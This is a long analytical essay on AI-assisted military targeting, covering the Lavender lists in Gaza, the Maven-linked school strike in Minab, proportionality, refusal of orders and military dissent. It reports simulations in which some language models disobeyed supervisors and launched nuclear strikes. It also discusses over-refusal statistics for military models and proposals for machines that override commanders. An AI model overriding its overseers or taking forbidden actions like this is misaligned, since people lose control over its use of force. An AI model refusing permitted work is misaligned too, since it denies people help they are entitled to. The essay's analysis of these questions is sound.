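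Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Four said that Lavender had flagged some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and said, "I had zero added value as a human" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled*, 2024).

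That check could catch very few mistakes. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. The men among them would have passed the check. If one flag in ten was wrong, the 37,000 included about 3,700 people who weren't fighters, though that estimate depends on the early sample. A senior officer, B., said superiors shouted for more targets, and on days when there weren't enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold brings in people who resemble fighters less closely, so the error rate probably rose above the sample's.

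The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed lawful targets. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, that its procedures require an assessment of expected civilian harm for each target, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The IDF has been more open about how fast it produces targets. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

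The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with evidence that Human Rights Watch collected. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The claim about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because people under pressure can reduce a required independent check to a glance.

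Nobody outside the military can establish how common such glances were. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' claims, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepted that a full assessment would need access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of a personal routine, so there is much stronger evidence that the tools exist than of how long a review typically took.

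If the reported numbers are right, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Kochavi said the targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them reviewed names for ten hours a day, they would finish in about one hour at 20 seconds per person and about six days at 20 minutes per person.

| Time per person | Total work | Time needed by 200 reviewers |
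|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 1 hour |
| 20 minutes | 12,300 hours | about 6 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 37 days |

On paper, then, the army could have reviewed each target for far longer. The staff had other work, and more time with the same phone records might not have revealed much. But the officer who took 20 seconds per target also reported handling "dozens" a day, and reviewing sixty at that speed takes 20 minutes. Another officer told Abraham that the army doesn't want to invest manpower and time in checking a junior militant, and has to live with the mistakes. The shortage of review time therefore came largely from the army's own choices. If 20-minute reviews had caught half of the 3,700 mistaken flags, they would have taken about six and a half extra hours of staff time for each person removed from the list.

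Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions. They also argue that an army that accepts errors in 10 percent of cases accepts that it is virtually certain to attack people it is forbidden to attack. The argument about precautions is stronger, because any army that makes thousands of attacks can be virtually certain that some will hit the wrong people, and the law doesn't forbid all its attacks for that reason. The law does require attackers to make feasible checks, and the calculation suggests that much longer checks were feasible.

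### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Maven Smart System generated hundreds of the target coordinates, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven by then included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Reviewers could therefore receive a target together with an argument that striking it was lawful. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

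On that first day a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, most of them children. A later UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A wall had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website, but US intelligence still listed the site as military.

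The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the explanations come from officials who described its findings to reporters. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a program that was not linked to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

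Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

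It is still uncertain how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). All three statements could be true, since people left the wrong entry in the database, the software may have turned it into a recommendation, and a person probably approved the strike.

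A longer review might not have saved the school. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, which 14 desks staffed around the clock could do in a day. But a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on this file would have seen a military label and satellite images that were reportedly seven years old. Finding the mistake required a source outside the file, such as a recent image or the school's website. US doctrine includes target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, but vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

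The hurry over this building was also hard to justify. Unlike a launcher, a building can't move, and the side that opens a war chooses when to start. Hitting many sites at once may bring surprise, a real military advantage, but planners can check fixed sites in the weeks before.

In March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats sent letters to the Pentagon. The House letter asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. An investigation began that month, but its results were still secret in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays to a related intelligence review, and lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold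 the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack on the school and another on a sports club in Lamerd, and that the school strike was a war crime. The United States has denied this. The reports about outdated data concern only the school.

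### Judging proportionality in a hurry

An analyst with a recent satellite image can establish fairly quickly that a building is a school. Deciding whether expected civilian deaths would be excessive is harder to speed up, because no image contains the answer. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines how software can reduce this judgement to arithmetic.

The tendency is older than AI. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior fighter whom Lavender marked. The IDF says it does not make such assessments by category.

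Suppose the cut-off is 15 civilian deaths, and software estimates that bombing a house will kill one junior fighter and 14 civilians. The strike passes, although nobody has judged whether killing this man that night is worth 14 civilian lives, as the law requires the commander to do. A thousand such strikes would kill 14,000 civilians without anyone having made that judgement.

A cut-off can also protect civilians. If it is zero, any strike likely to kill a civilian needs a senior commander's approval. But there are few senior commanders, and when software produces hundreds of targets a day, they have a reason to raise the cut-off so that fewer requests reach them.

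Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one is given. If a program predicts five deaths and the commander then learns that several families have moved into the building, the commander may raise the estimate only to eight when 25 people are inside. The first estimate may also be inaccurate. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli tool that tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza by locating over a million mobile phones. After Israel cut the electricity supply, many residents would have struggled to charge their phones, so a block full of families could look nearly empty.

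Very long target lists can also lead staff to skip verification altogether. The legal standard adds a difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. If only the software's estimate arrives in time, a commander who relies on it may look reasonable, and the decision to work at that speed goes unexamined.

Dorsey accepts that such software can improve a commander's understanding of the battlefield and sometimes help prevent violations, so she recommends training and safeguards rather than a ban. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt rules, including limits on speed and scale that keep the work within people's mental capacity.

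### The military case for speed

Armies have good reasons to want fast targeting. A rocket launcher may fire and leave within a quarter of an hour. If soldiers need 40 minutes to find and identify it, they can't hit it, and it will fire again at a town or at them. If software cuts those steps to five minutes, the commander gains ten minutes for a review that was impossible before. So faster detection can give people more time to judge, provided that they don't have to use that time on additional targets. According to Human Rights Watch, promoters of Asgard, the British targeting network tested in Estonia, instead presented cutting targeting time from hours or days to minutes as a way to double the army's lethality.

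Competition also pushes armies to decide quickly. An army that pauses while its enemy doesn't may lose the guns it was deciding how to use, and Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of falling behind already influences the major powers. That fear is well founded in artillery duels and air defence, where each side's speed limits how long the other has to decide. It is a much weaker reason to rush through a list of houses where junior fighters sleep, because most of them will probably be there the next night too.

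Supporters also expect better information, since software can combine more sources than any staff could read. This helps when the sources are independent. In Minab, a single outdated entry caused errors in everything that relied on it. Military Times reported that, according to Defense Department data, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. But slower human work isn't necessarily reliable either, as the repeated reviews of the Minab building show.

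B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and exhaustion do distort judgement, and a program scores its thousandth file the same way as its first. However, people still choose the threshold score, and by B.'s own account they lowered it under pressure from their superiors. Reviewers also get tired, and getting new targets every morning makes that worse.

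The same speed could help find mistakes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the sites on a target list with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A program could probably have checked the first day's 1,000 targets this way within minutes, and a school with its own website should have been easy to find. Someone would still have had to read the warning and take the school off the list on a day when commanders wanted more than 1,000 strikes.

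## Whether people in a chain of command can disagree and refuse

Taking a school off a target list on the first day of a war means telling a commander that one of the day's strikes should not happen. Somebody has to notice the mistake, object to it and persuade a superior to act, and mistakes can slip through at each step. The share of wrong recommendations that an armed force stops is therefore

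share stopped = s × v × a

where s is the share of errors that reviewers notice, v is the share of those that they object to, and a is the share of objections that their superiors act on. If reviewers notice 60 percent of the errors, object to half of what they notice and win half of their objections, the force stops 15 percent. Training that raises s to 90 percent brings the total to only about 23 percent. Raising both v and a to 90 percent, with reviewers no more skilled than before, brings it to 49 percent.

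An officer asked to approve a strike on a truck has career reasons not to refuse. If the officer approves and the truck was carrying flour, the mistake may never be discovered, but a refusal is visible at once because the queue grows and the unit's target count falls. Suppose a refusal does one unit of damage to a career, while approving a wrong strike does 100 units but comes to light only once in 200 cases. Approving a strike that is certainly wrong then does an expected half a unit of damage, so an officer who cared only about promotion would approve it. Most officers also have a conscience, but an army can discourage refusal without punishing anyone, by noting that an officer is slow. Israeli intelligence staff said that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum, only people who reject a request must give a signed explanation.

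### The duty to refuse a criminal order

In 1968 US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder, though he said he had been following orders to clear the village. The review court, quoted in Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, held that obedience excuses a subordinate unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. The statute of the International Criminal Court similarly allows a defence of superior orders only if the order was not "manifestly unlawful", and it treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful.

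Soldiers who refuse an order that is not clearly illegal take a considerable risk. The US Manual for Courts-Martial, as quoted in My Military Benefits' *Refusing an Illegal Military Order*, lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal, but the military court would not let him present that defence. According to War on the Rocks, an order is not "palpably illegal" when both sides have a plausible legal argument. According to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*, disagreeing with a policy does not excuse disobedience, and a subordinate's own view that an order is unlawful does not settle whether it is.

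Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where a soldier may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Under either rule, soldiers must judge the order themselves, usually in a hurry. The Orders Project (2025), which puts US service members in touch with lawyers, warns that they can be disciplined for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one. Legal advice may help someone before deployment, but an officer with half a minute to decide has no time to get it.

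The narrow test works for a massacre, because anyone present can see that it is wrong. But an error in software or data can make an unlawful strike look lawful. The file on the school in Minab described it as a military site, so an order to strike it would not have looked criminal to anyone who read the file. The Cove, an Australian Army website, noted in 2026 that Australian doctrine doesn't yet settle what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI-derived recommendation.

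An operator who doubts a lawful-looking recommendation has to rely on the rules about doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, to presume that a house or a school is not in military use, and to call off a mistaken attack. These rules are more useful to the operator than the duty to refuse, because the operator can ask for another drone pass without accusing anybody of a crime. The operator can also consult a legal adviser, pass the decision upwards, or ask for the order in writing. But the protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough, and its presumption about buildings doesn't clearly extend to a truck. A superior who is short of time can call the operator's doubt unreasonable and tell somebody else to approve the strike.

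Recent events in the United States have probably made service members more cautious about raising such doubts. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds published a video urging troops to refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings that could have reduced Kelly's rank and pension. *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reports that the censure letter accused Kelly of counselling troops to refuse particular lawful operations. In February 2026 federal judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment as a violation of free speech. Leon cited a brief in which former senior officers warned that many service members were already keeping silent on public matters for fear of retaliation.

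The ruling protects retired officers. Rizzo writes in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* that the armed forces may still punish serving members for remarks they consider insubordinate.

### Holding back when the law permits killing

A soldier may also want to refuse a lawful strike. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had an enemy soldier in his sights but didn't shoot. The man was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected five such stories of soldiers who spared enemies they were entitled to kill.

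In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use these stories to argue against autonomous weapons. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Those laws permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so an army can choose to kill fewer people than the law allows. Soldiers sometimes spare lawful targets, out of pity or for no clear reason. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would not, so it could replace selective killing with killing to the full extent that the law permits, "all the time, against all legitimate targets".

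Shany and Shereshevsky also see a loss of dignity on both sides. They argue that a soldier who can decline to fire is still a person making choices, and that the person targeted can hope, however faintly, that the enemy will relent. Shany and Shereshevsky look for legal support mainly in human rights law, since the laws of war do not explicitly require human control. The UN Human Rights Committee, on which Shany then sat, stated in 2019 that nobody should put autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept a legal duty derived this way.

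Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that could outweigh soldiers' loss of choice. They want states to make a strong case for such an improvement, ideally in the legal review of each weapon. Suppose soldiers encounter 1,000 enemy fighters, spare 20 and kill the rest. They also kill 30 civilians by mistake or in anger. A machine facing the same fighters spares none and kills ten civilians. Both kill 1,010 people, but the machine kills 20 more fighters and 20 fewer civilians. Most people would probably prefer the machine, because fighters are lawful targets and civilians aren't. Shany and Shereshevsky would ask whether the gain is large enough to justify taking the choice away from soldiers, but they don't say how large it would have to be.

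The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes the more basic objection that anyone who counts the times soldiers showed compassion must also count the times they killed civilians out of hatred or fear. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the ability to choose matters whatever the motive, and they value even a decision to spare somebody on a whim. That reply makes their position harder to defend, because the same freedom that may save a fighter whom the law allows soldiers to kill also puts civilians at risk. If a soldier at a checkpoint is free to ignore the rules, a family driving up to it has to hope that he is calm, and a machine that never fired at civilians would be safer for them.

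Artillery poses another difficulty for this argument. A gun crew that fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away never sees the people it may hit, yet few people regard the shell as an insult to human dignity. The crew can decide not to fire, but so can an officer about to launch an autonomous drone. The difference is that the shell lands perhaps a minute after that decision, while the drone may search for hours, and how many people it may find in that time also matters. On this reading, the argument is strong against weapons that hunt people over a wide area for a long time, and weak against short attacks on objects.

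Engineers might also build restraint into a weapon, for instance by programming it not to attack anyone who is undressed or unarmed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their case, but they doubt that states plan to do it and point out that programmed mercy is still decided in advance. For the man with the trousers, though, a rule that reliably spared him would be worth more than a small chance of facing a soldier who, like Orwell, chose not to shoot.

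Shany and Shereshevsky mostly exempt decision-support software from their argument because the person who approves a strike can still formally refuse. They note that soldiers have always been under pressure from comrades and superiors, and that courts still hold them responsible. But the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could also formally refuse. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) disagrees with them, arguing that human authorisation does not by itself make the judgement meaningful. This seems right even on their own terms, because Orwell relented after seeing something, and a reviewer who gets a name, a score and an address sees nothing that could prompt a change of heart.

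### Machines that refuse

If people find it hard to refuse orders, engineers could perhaps build machines that refuse for them, as Grimal and Pollard proposed in 2021. They imagine a future AI that checks every order against the laws of war, keeps verifying the target and recalculating proportionality, and looks for signs that the commander is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. It would reject unlawful orders, and lawful ones that showed signs of human error. Several independent programs would each make one determination, so that no single program decided everything. Grimal and Pollard test the idea on the most extreme case, a machine that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon, and think the duty to take precautions may one day oblige commanders to use such systems.

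They draw a comparison with the anti-stall system in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They note that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. A machine that can overrule a mistaken human can also overrule one who is right, as happened in two crashes before the grounding, when the software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts and 346 people died.

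An AI system can also disobey by using force it was ordered not to use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations with twelve language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. These were role-playing exercises, not tests of any weapon, but they are a good reason not to give AI systems general permission to depart from orders.

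Existing language models refuse many requests, but not on the basis of legal analysis. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), by FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at a company that builds such models, reports that public models rejected up to 98.2 percent of a set of legitimate questions written by US Army veterans, and argues that military models should never refuse. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes similarly indiscriminate refusals in civilian life, where models refuse to help people evade even unjust or absurd rules. A model that rejects questions because they mention explosives will obstruct a medic as readily as a war criminal, so soldiers would have good reason to switch to a model that never refuses, but that model would also help with an unlawful strike.

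A safer design would let software delay an attack but never start one. The map check that targeting experts suggested after Minab, for example, could put a strike on hold, and a named officer would have to look at the evidence before lifting the hold. The people in charge would still make the decision, and there would be a record if they decided badly. The design does not suit missile defence, where a delay may kill the people the battery protects. Its usefulness elsewhere depends on whether officers read the warnings or learn to click through them.

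### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's output took place near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when a siren sounded and a screen indicated a missile launch from the United States. Four more launch warnings followed, and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls sitting still for several seconds, unable to pick up the telephone. Then he rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alerts.

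Petrov had several reasons for doubt. Operators in a separate group told him they had registered no missiles. The signal had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure a real one could do so that easily. His training had also led him to expect an American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He still wasn't certain, and later put the odds at 50-50.

It isn't clear that Petrov disobeyed. The BBC calls his decision a breach of instructions because the protocol required him to rely on the computer readings. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes him looking for visual confirmation, judging the alarm false and reporting that judgement to a higher command centre. In this account, he did his job well and his report went up the chain of command in the usual way.

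People often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but specialists are divided. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's centre and is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if none had, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig explains that Soviet procedure was then to wait until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory confirmed the attack. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account of the procedures is more detailed, but people don't always follow procedures in a crisis, and relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn.

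The Soviet procedure also helps to show why it was reasonable for Petrov to report a malfunction even at odds of 50-50. If the attack had been real, the leadership would have lost some minutes of warning, but the country could still have struck back because it had planned its forces to survive a first strike. If the alarm was false, reporting an attack would have put pressure on frightened leaders to act and risked starting a war.

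Petrov had advantages that the officer with the truck lacks. He had an independent source of information and a direct line to headquarters, and no rule limited how long he could think. He attributed his decision partly to his civilian education, and believed that his colleagues, who had been trained to give and obey orders, would have reported the alarm as real. His superiors praised him at first but then reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. He kept silent about the incident for ten years.

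### Israel's devil's advocates

An army can also assign people to disagree. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it acquired certain long-range weapons. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Southern Command, argued in two reports in the first days of October that an Egyptian exercise was cover for an invasion. His superior did not pass the reports on, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

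Military intelligence afterwards set up a small devil's advocate unit. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the analysts' assessments, write papers arguing for the opposite conclusion, and explore dangers that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Any analyst may also write a paper disagreeing with their own department, and Kuperwasser says senior officers don't hold it against them.

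In 2023 the prevailing view in Israel was that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's-advocate unit warned several times in the weeks before 7 October that this view might be wrong, and the army didn't change its preparations. The New York Times reported that an analyst in the signals intelligence unit had also warned, in July 2023, that a Hamas exercise closely resembled an attack plan Israel had obtained the year before. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

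Unlike Siman-Tov's warnings, the unit's papers reached the top. But the people there don't seem to have had to explain why they disagreed with a paper, or say what evidence would change their minds. Hindsight may also have biased the press reports about the unit, because journalists had little reason to look for times when it predicted an attack that never came.

There is also a deeper weakness in giving someone the job of disagreeing. A warning raises the probability of an attack according to the formula

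odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if an attack is coming) / P(warning if none is coming)

A unit that must always argue the contrary case will write its paper whether the official view is right or wrong, so the paper's existence tells the reader almost nothing. Only its arguments can change the reader's mind, and a busy general may not read them. When an analyst volunteers an objection, the objection itself is evidence. Suppose that such analysts speak up in 60 percent of the cases where the official view is wrong and in 5 percent of those where it is right. An objection is then 12 times as likely when the official view is wrong, and a danger that seemed 2 percent likely becomes about 20 percent likely. In that situation, a sensible commander would at least move some troops.

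### Experiments on dissent

In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments, mostly with students working on business problems. Some participants received only an expert's recommended plan. Others also received either a devil's advocate's critique of the plan or a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Participants who saw the critique generally did better than those who saw only the plan, but it was unclear whether the counter-plan helped. An assigned critique is therefore better than none, at least when readers have time to consider it and no stake in the original plan.

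David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups using either method made better recommendations than groups that simply sought agreement. However, members of the groups that sought agreement were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily, and were more willing to keep working together. This difference matters in a military unit, whose members depend on one another for their lives, and it may explain why commanders tire of official critics.

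In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared small groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the others and groups in which one member argued against them as an assigned devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three versions of the devil's advocate role that the researchers tried. In a related experiment, people who had faced an assigned advocate tended to think up further arguments for the opinion they already had, perhaps because they felt that the exercise had dealt with the objections. The researchers measured the number and quality of ideas in a laboratory, so applying the results to an intelligence directorate is a large extrapolation, but they point in the same direction as the calculation about warnings.

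Real dissenters are useful only if they speak up, and flight crews often don't. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed more than 1,700 crew members of a European airline in 2012. Respondents had kept silent in about half of the situations where they thought they should have raised a safety problem. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The figure is rough because it relies on their recollections. Airlines train crews to speak up, and a crew member who keeps quiet could die from the mistake. Members of a targeting unit, whose mistakes kill strangers, are unlikely to speak up more often.

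Accident reports are consistent with this. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to adequately monitor or challenge one another's errors, and the captain was usually flying. Airlines now teach junior pilots to object in set stages, from asking a question to giving a clear warning to taking over the controls. A junior military officer normally cannot take that last step and take over from a commander.

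One person's refusal can make the next easier. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About two in three of those alone with the experimenter went on to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. A second person in the operations room may therefore help, but only if that person is prepared to object openly. In Skitka's simulator, a second crew member who only shared the monitoring made no significant difference.

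### Red teams that lose the argument

A red team attacks its own side's plan or plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise costing about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. He sent messages by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, then launched a surprise attack with a mass of missiles and small boats that sank sixteen simulated American warships.

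The organisers restored the ships and continued because thousands of soldiers were waiting to practise the rest of the exercise. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, including where he could put his air defences, and he gave up his command in protest. The exercise had exposed a weakness in the fleet's defences, but it ended with an official American victory.

A red team for targeting software would try to make it fail, for example by disguising farm lorries as launchers or filling a database with old addresses. Its results are more useful than a general warning because anyone can repeat the test. They could still be set aside, as Van Riper's attack was, if the commander who wants the software also decides which results count.

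### Conditions for effective dissent

These cases and experiments suggest what an army would need to provide to give a reviewer's objection a real chance of stopping a strike.

Protecting people who object comes first because without it they won't use the other arrangements. The army can't promise immunity for every refusal, since units would fall apart if soldiers could disobey whenever they liked. But it can treat a reasoned request to delay a strike as part of the job, even when the doubt turns out to be mistaken. It should also leave delays out of staff performance figures. Otherwise an officer who stops two wrong strikes a week will look worse than a colleague who approves everything.

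An objection must also reach someone with the power to decide. Siman-Tov's reports stopped at his immediate superior, who had the most reason to find them embarrassing. The 2019 note on changes at the Minab site never reached the official target database. In a targeting unit, an objection should go automatically to an officer outside the team that proposed the strike and block the order until that officer responds.

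That officer must then be required to answer with reasons. The devil's-advocate unit had access but no right to an answer, so its warnings could be read and forgotten. Two sentences are enough. The officer might write that the second drone pass shows ammunition crates, or that the objection is correct and the strike is off. Having to write "I have no further evidence but approve it anyway" would probably be enough to stop some strikes.

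The reviewer needs time to form an objection, and the decider needs time to consider it. This takes a moderate amount of staff time. If a unit handles 1,000 requests a day and reviewers object to 5 percent of them, spending ten minutes on each objection takes a little over eight hours, roughly one additional officer's working day. If one objection in ten is right, that officer prevents five wrong strikes a day. At 5,000 requests, the unit would need five additional officers. If time runs out without an answer, the strike should lapse, unless a delay would put soldiers or civilians under fire. The default was the opposite in Trabucco's example of the Reaper drone, which fired because nobody had replied.

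The army needs a record of the objection, the answer, and what the strike hit. The record protects reviewers if superiors later accuse them of obstruction or complicity. It also lets the army compare objections with results and learn which reviewers and doubts to take seriously. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had reported an attack, because the computer's data supported it. A record would also give an officer who rejects the computer's answer some supporting evidence.

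A commander can still satisfy all these rules on paper by answering every objection with the same two sentences. Anyone who compared a few hundred entries would quickly notice, but the commander's own staff are unlikely to point it out, and the commander may have the authority to classify the file.

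## Oversight from outside the chain of command

A commander who classifies the file of objections hides it from anyone who might compare the entries. Outsiders can sometimes obtain such a file anyway, or learn by other means what a strike hit. Their careers don't depend on the commander, so they risk less than a junior officer would by calling a strike a mistake. They can publish what they find, and some can withhold something the armed forces need, such as a legislature's funding or a company's software.

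Outsiders usually know less than the people they are checking, because the armed forces hold most of the evidence and decide what to classify. The main overseers in the United States have the following access and powers.

| Overseer | What it can learn | What secrecy withholds | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Internal files, logs and interviews | Little in principle, but the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operations or intelligence | Documents, but no change of conduct |
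| Congress | Classified briefings, reports required by law, letters from whistleblowers | Whatever the department delays or leaves out, and members can't freely repeat classified material | Testimony and documents if a majority wants them, and conditions on money |
| Courts | Whatever the parties have to file | Material the government protects as a state secret | Compensation, release of records or an end to unlawful acts, in the cases they accept |
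| Journalists | Witnesses, sites, private video, leaks | Drone footage, intelligence, target files | Nothing, unless a court orders officials to release records |

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Analysts had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Corolla in another attack. They followed this one for about eight hours and thought the containers men loaded into it held explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the drone attack a "righteous strike".

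Nine days later The New York Times published an investigation. Its reporters had obtained security-camera footage from the driver's workplace, spoken to his colleagues and relatives, and asked weapons experts to examine pictures of the damage. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had spent the day driving colleagues around. He had filled the containers with water to take home. The experts saw no sign of the second explosion that the military had cited as evidence of a bomb. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted that the strike was a "tragic mistake". It had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

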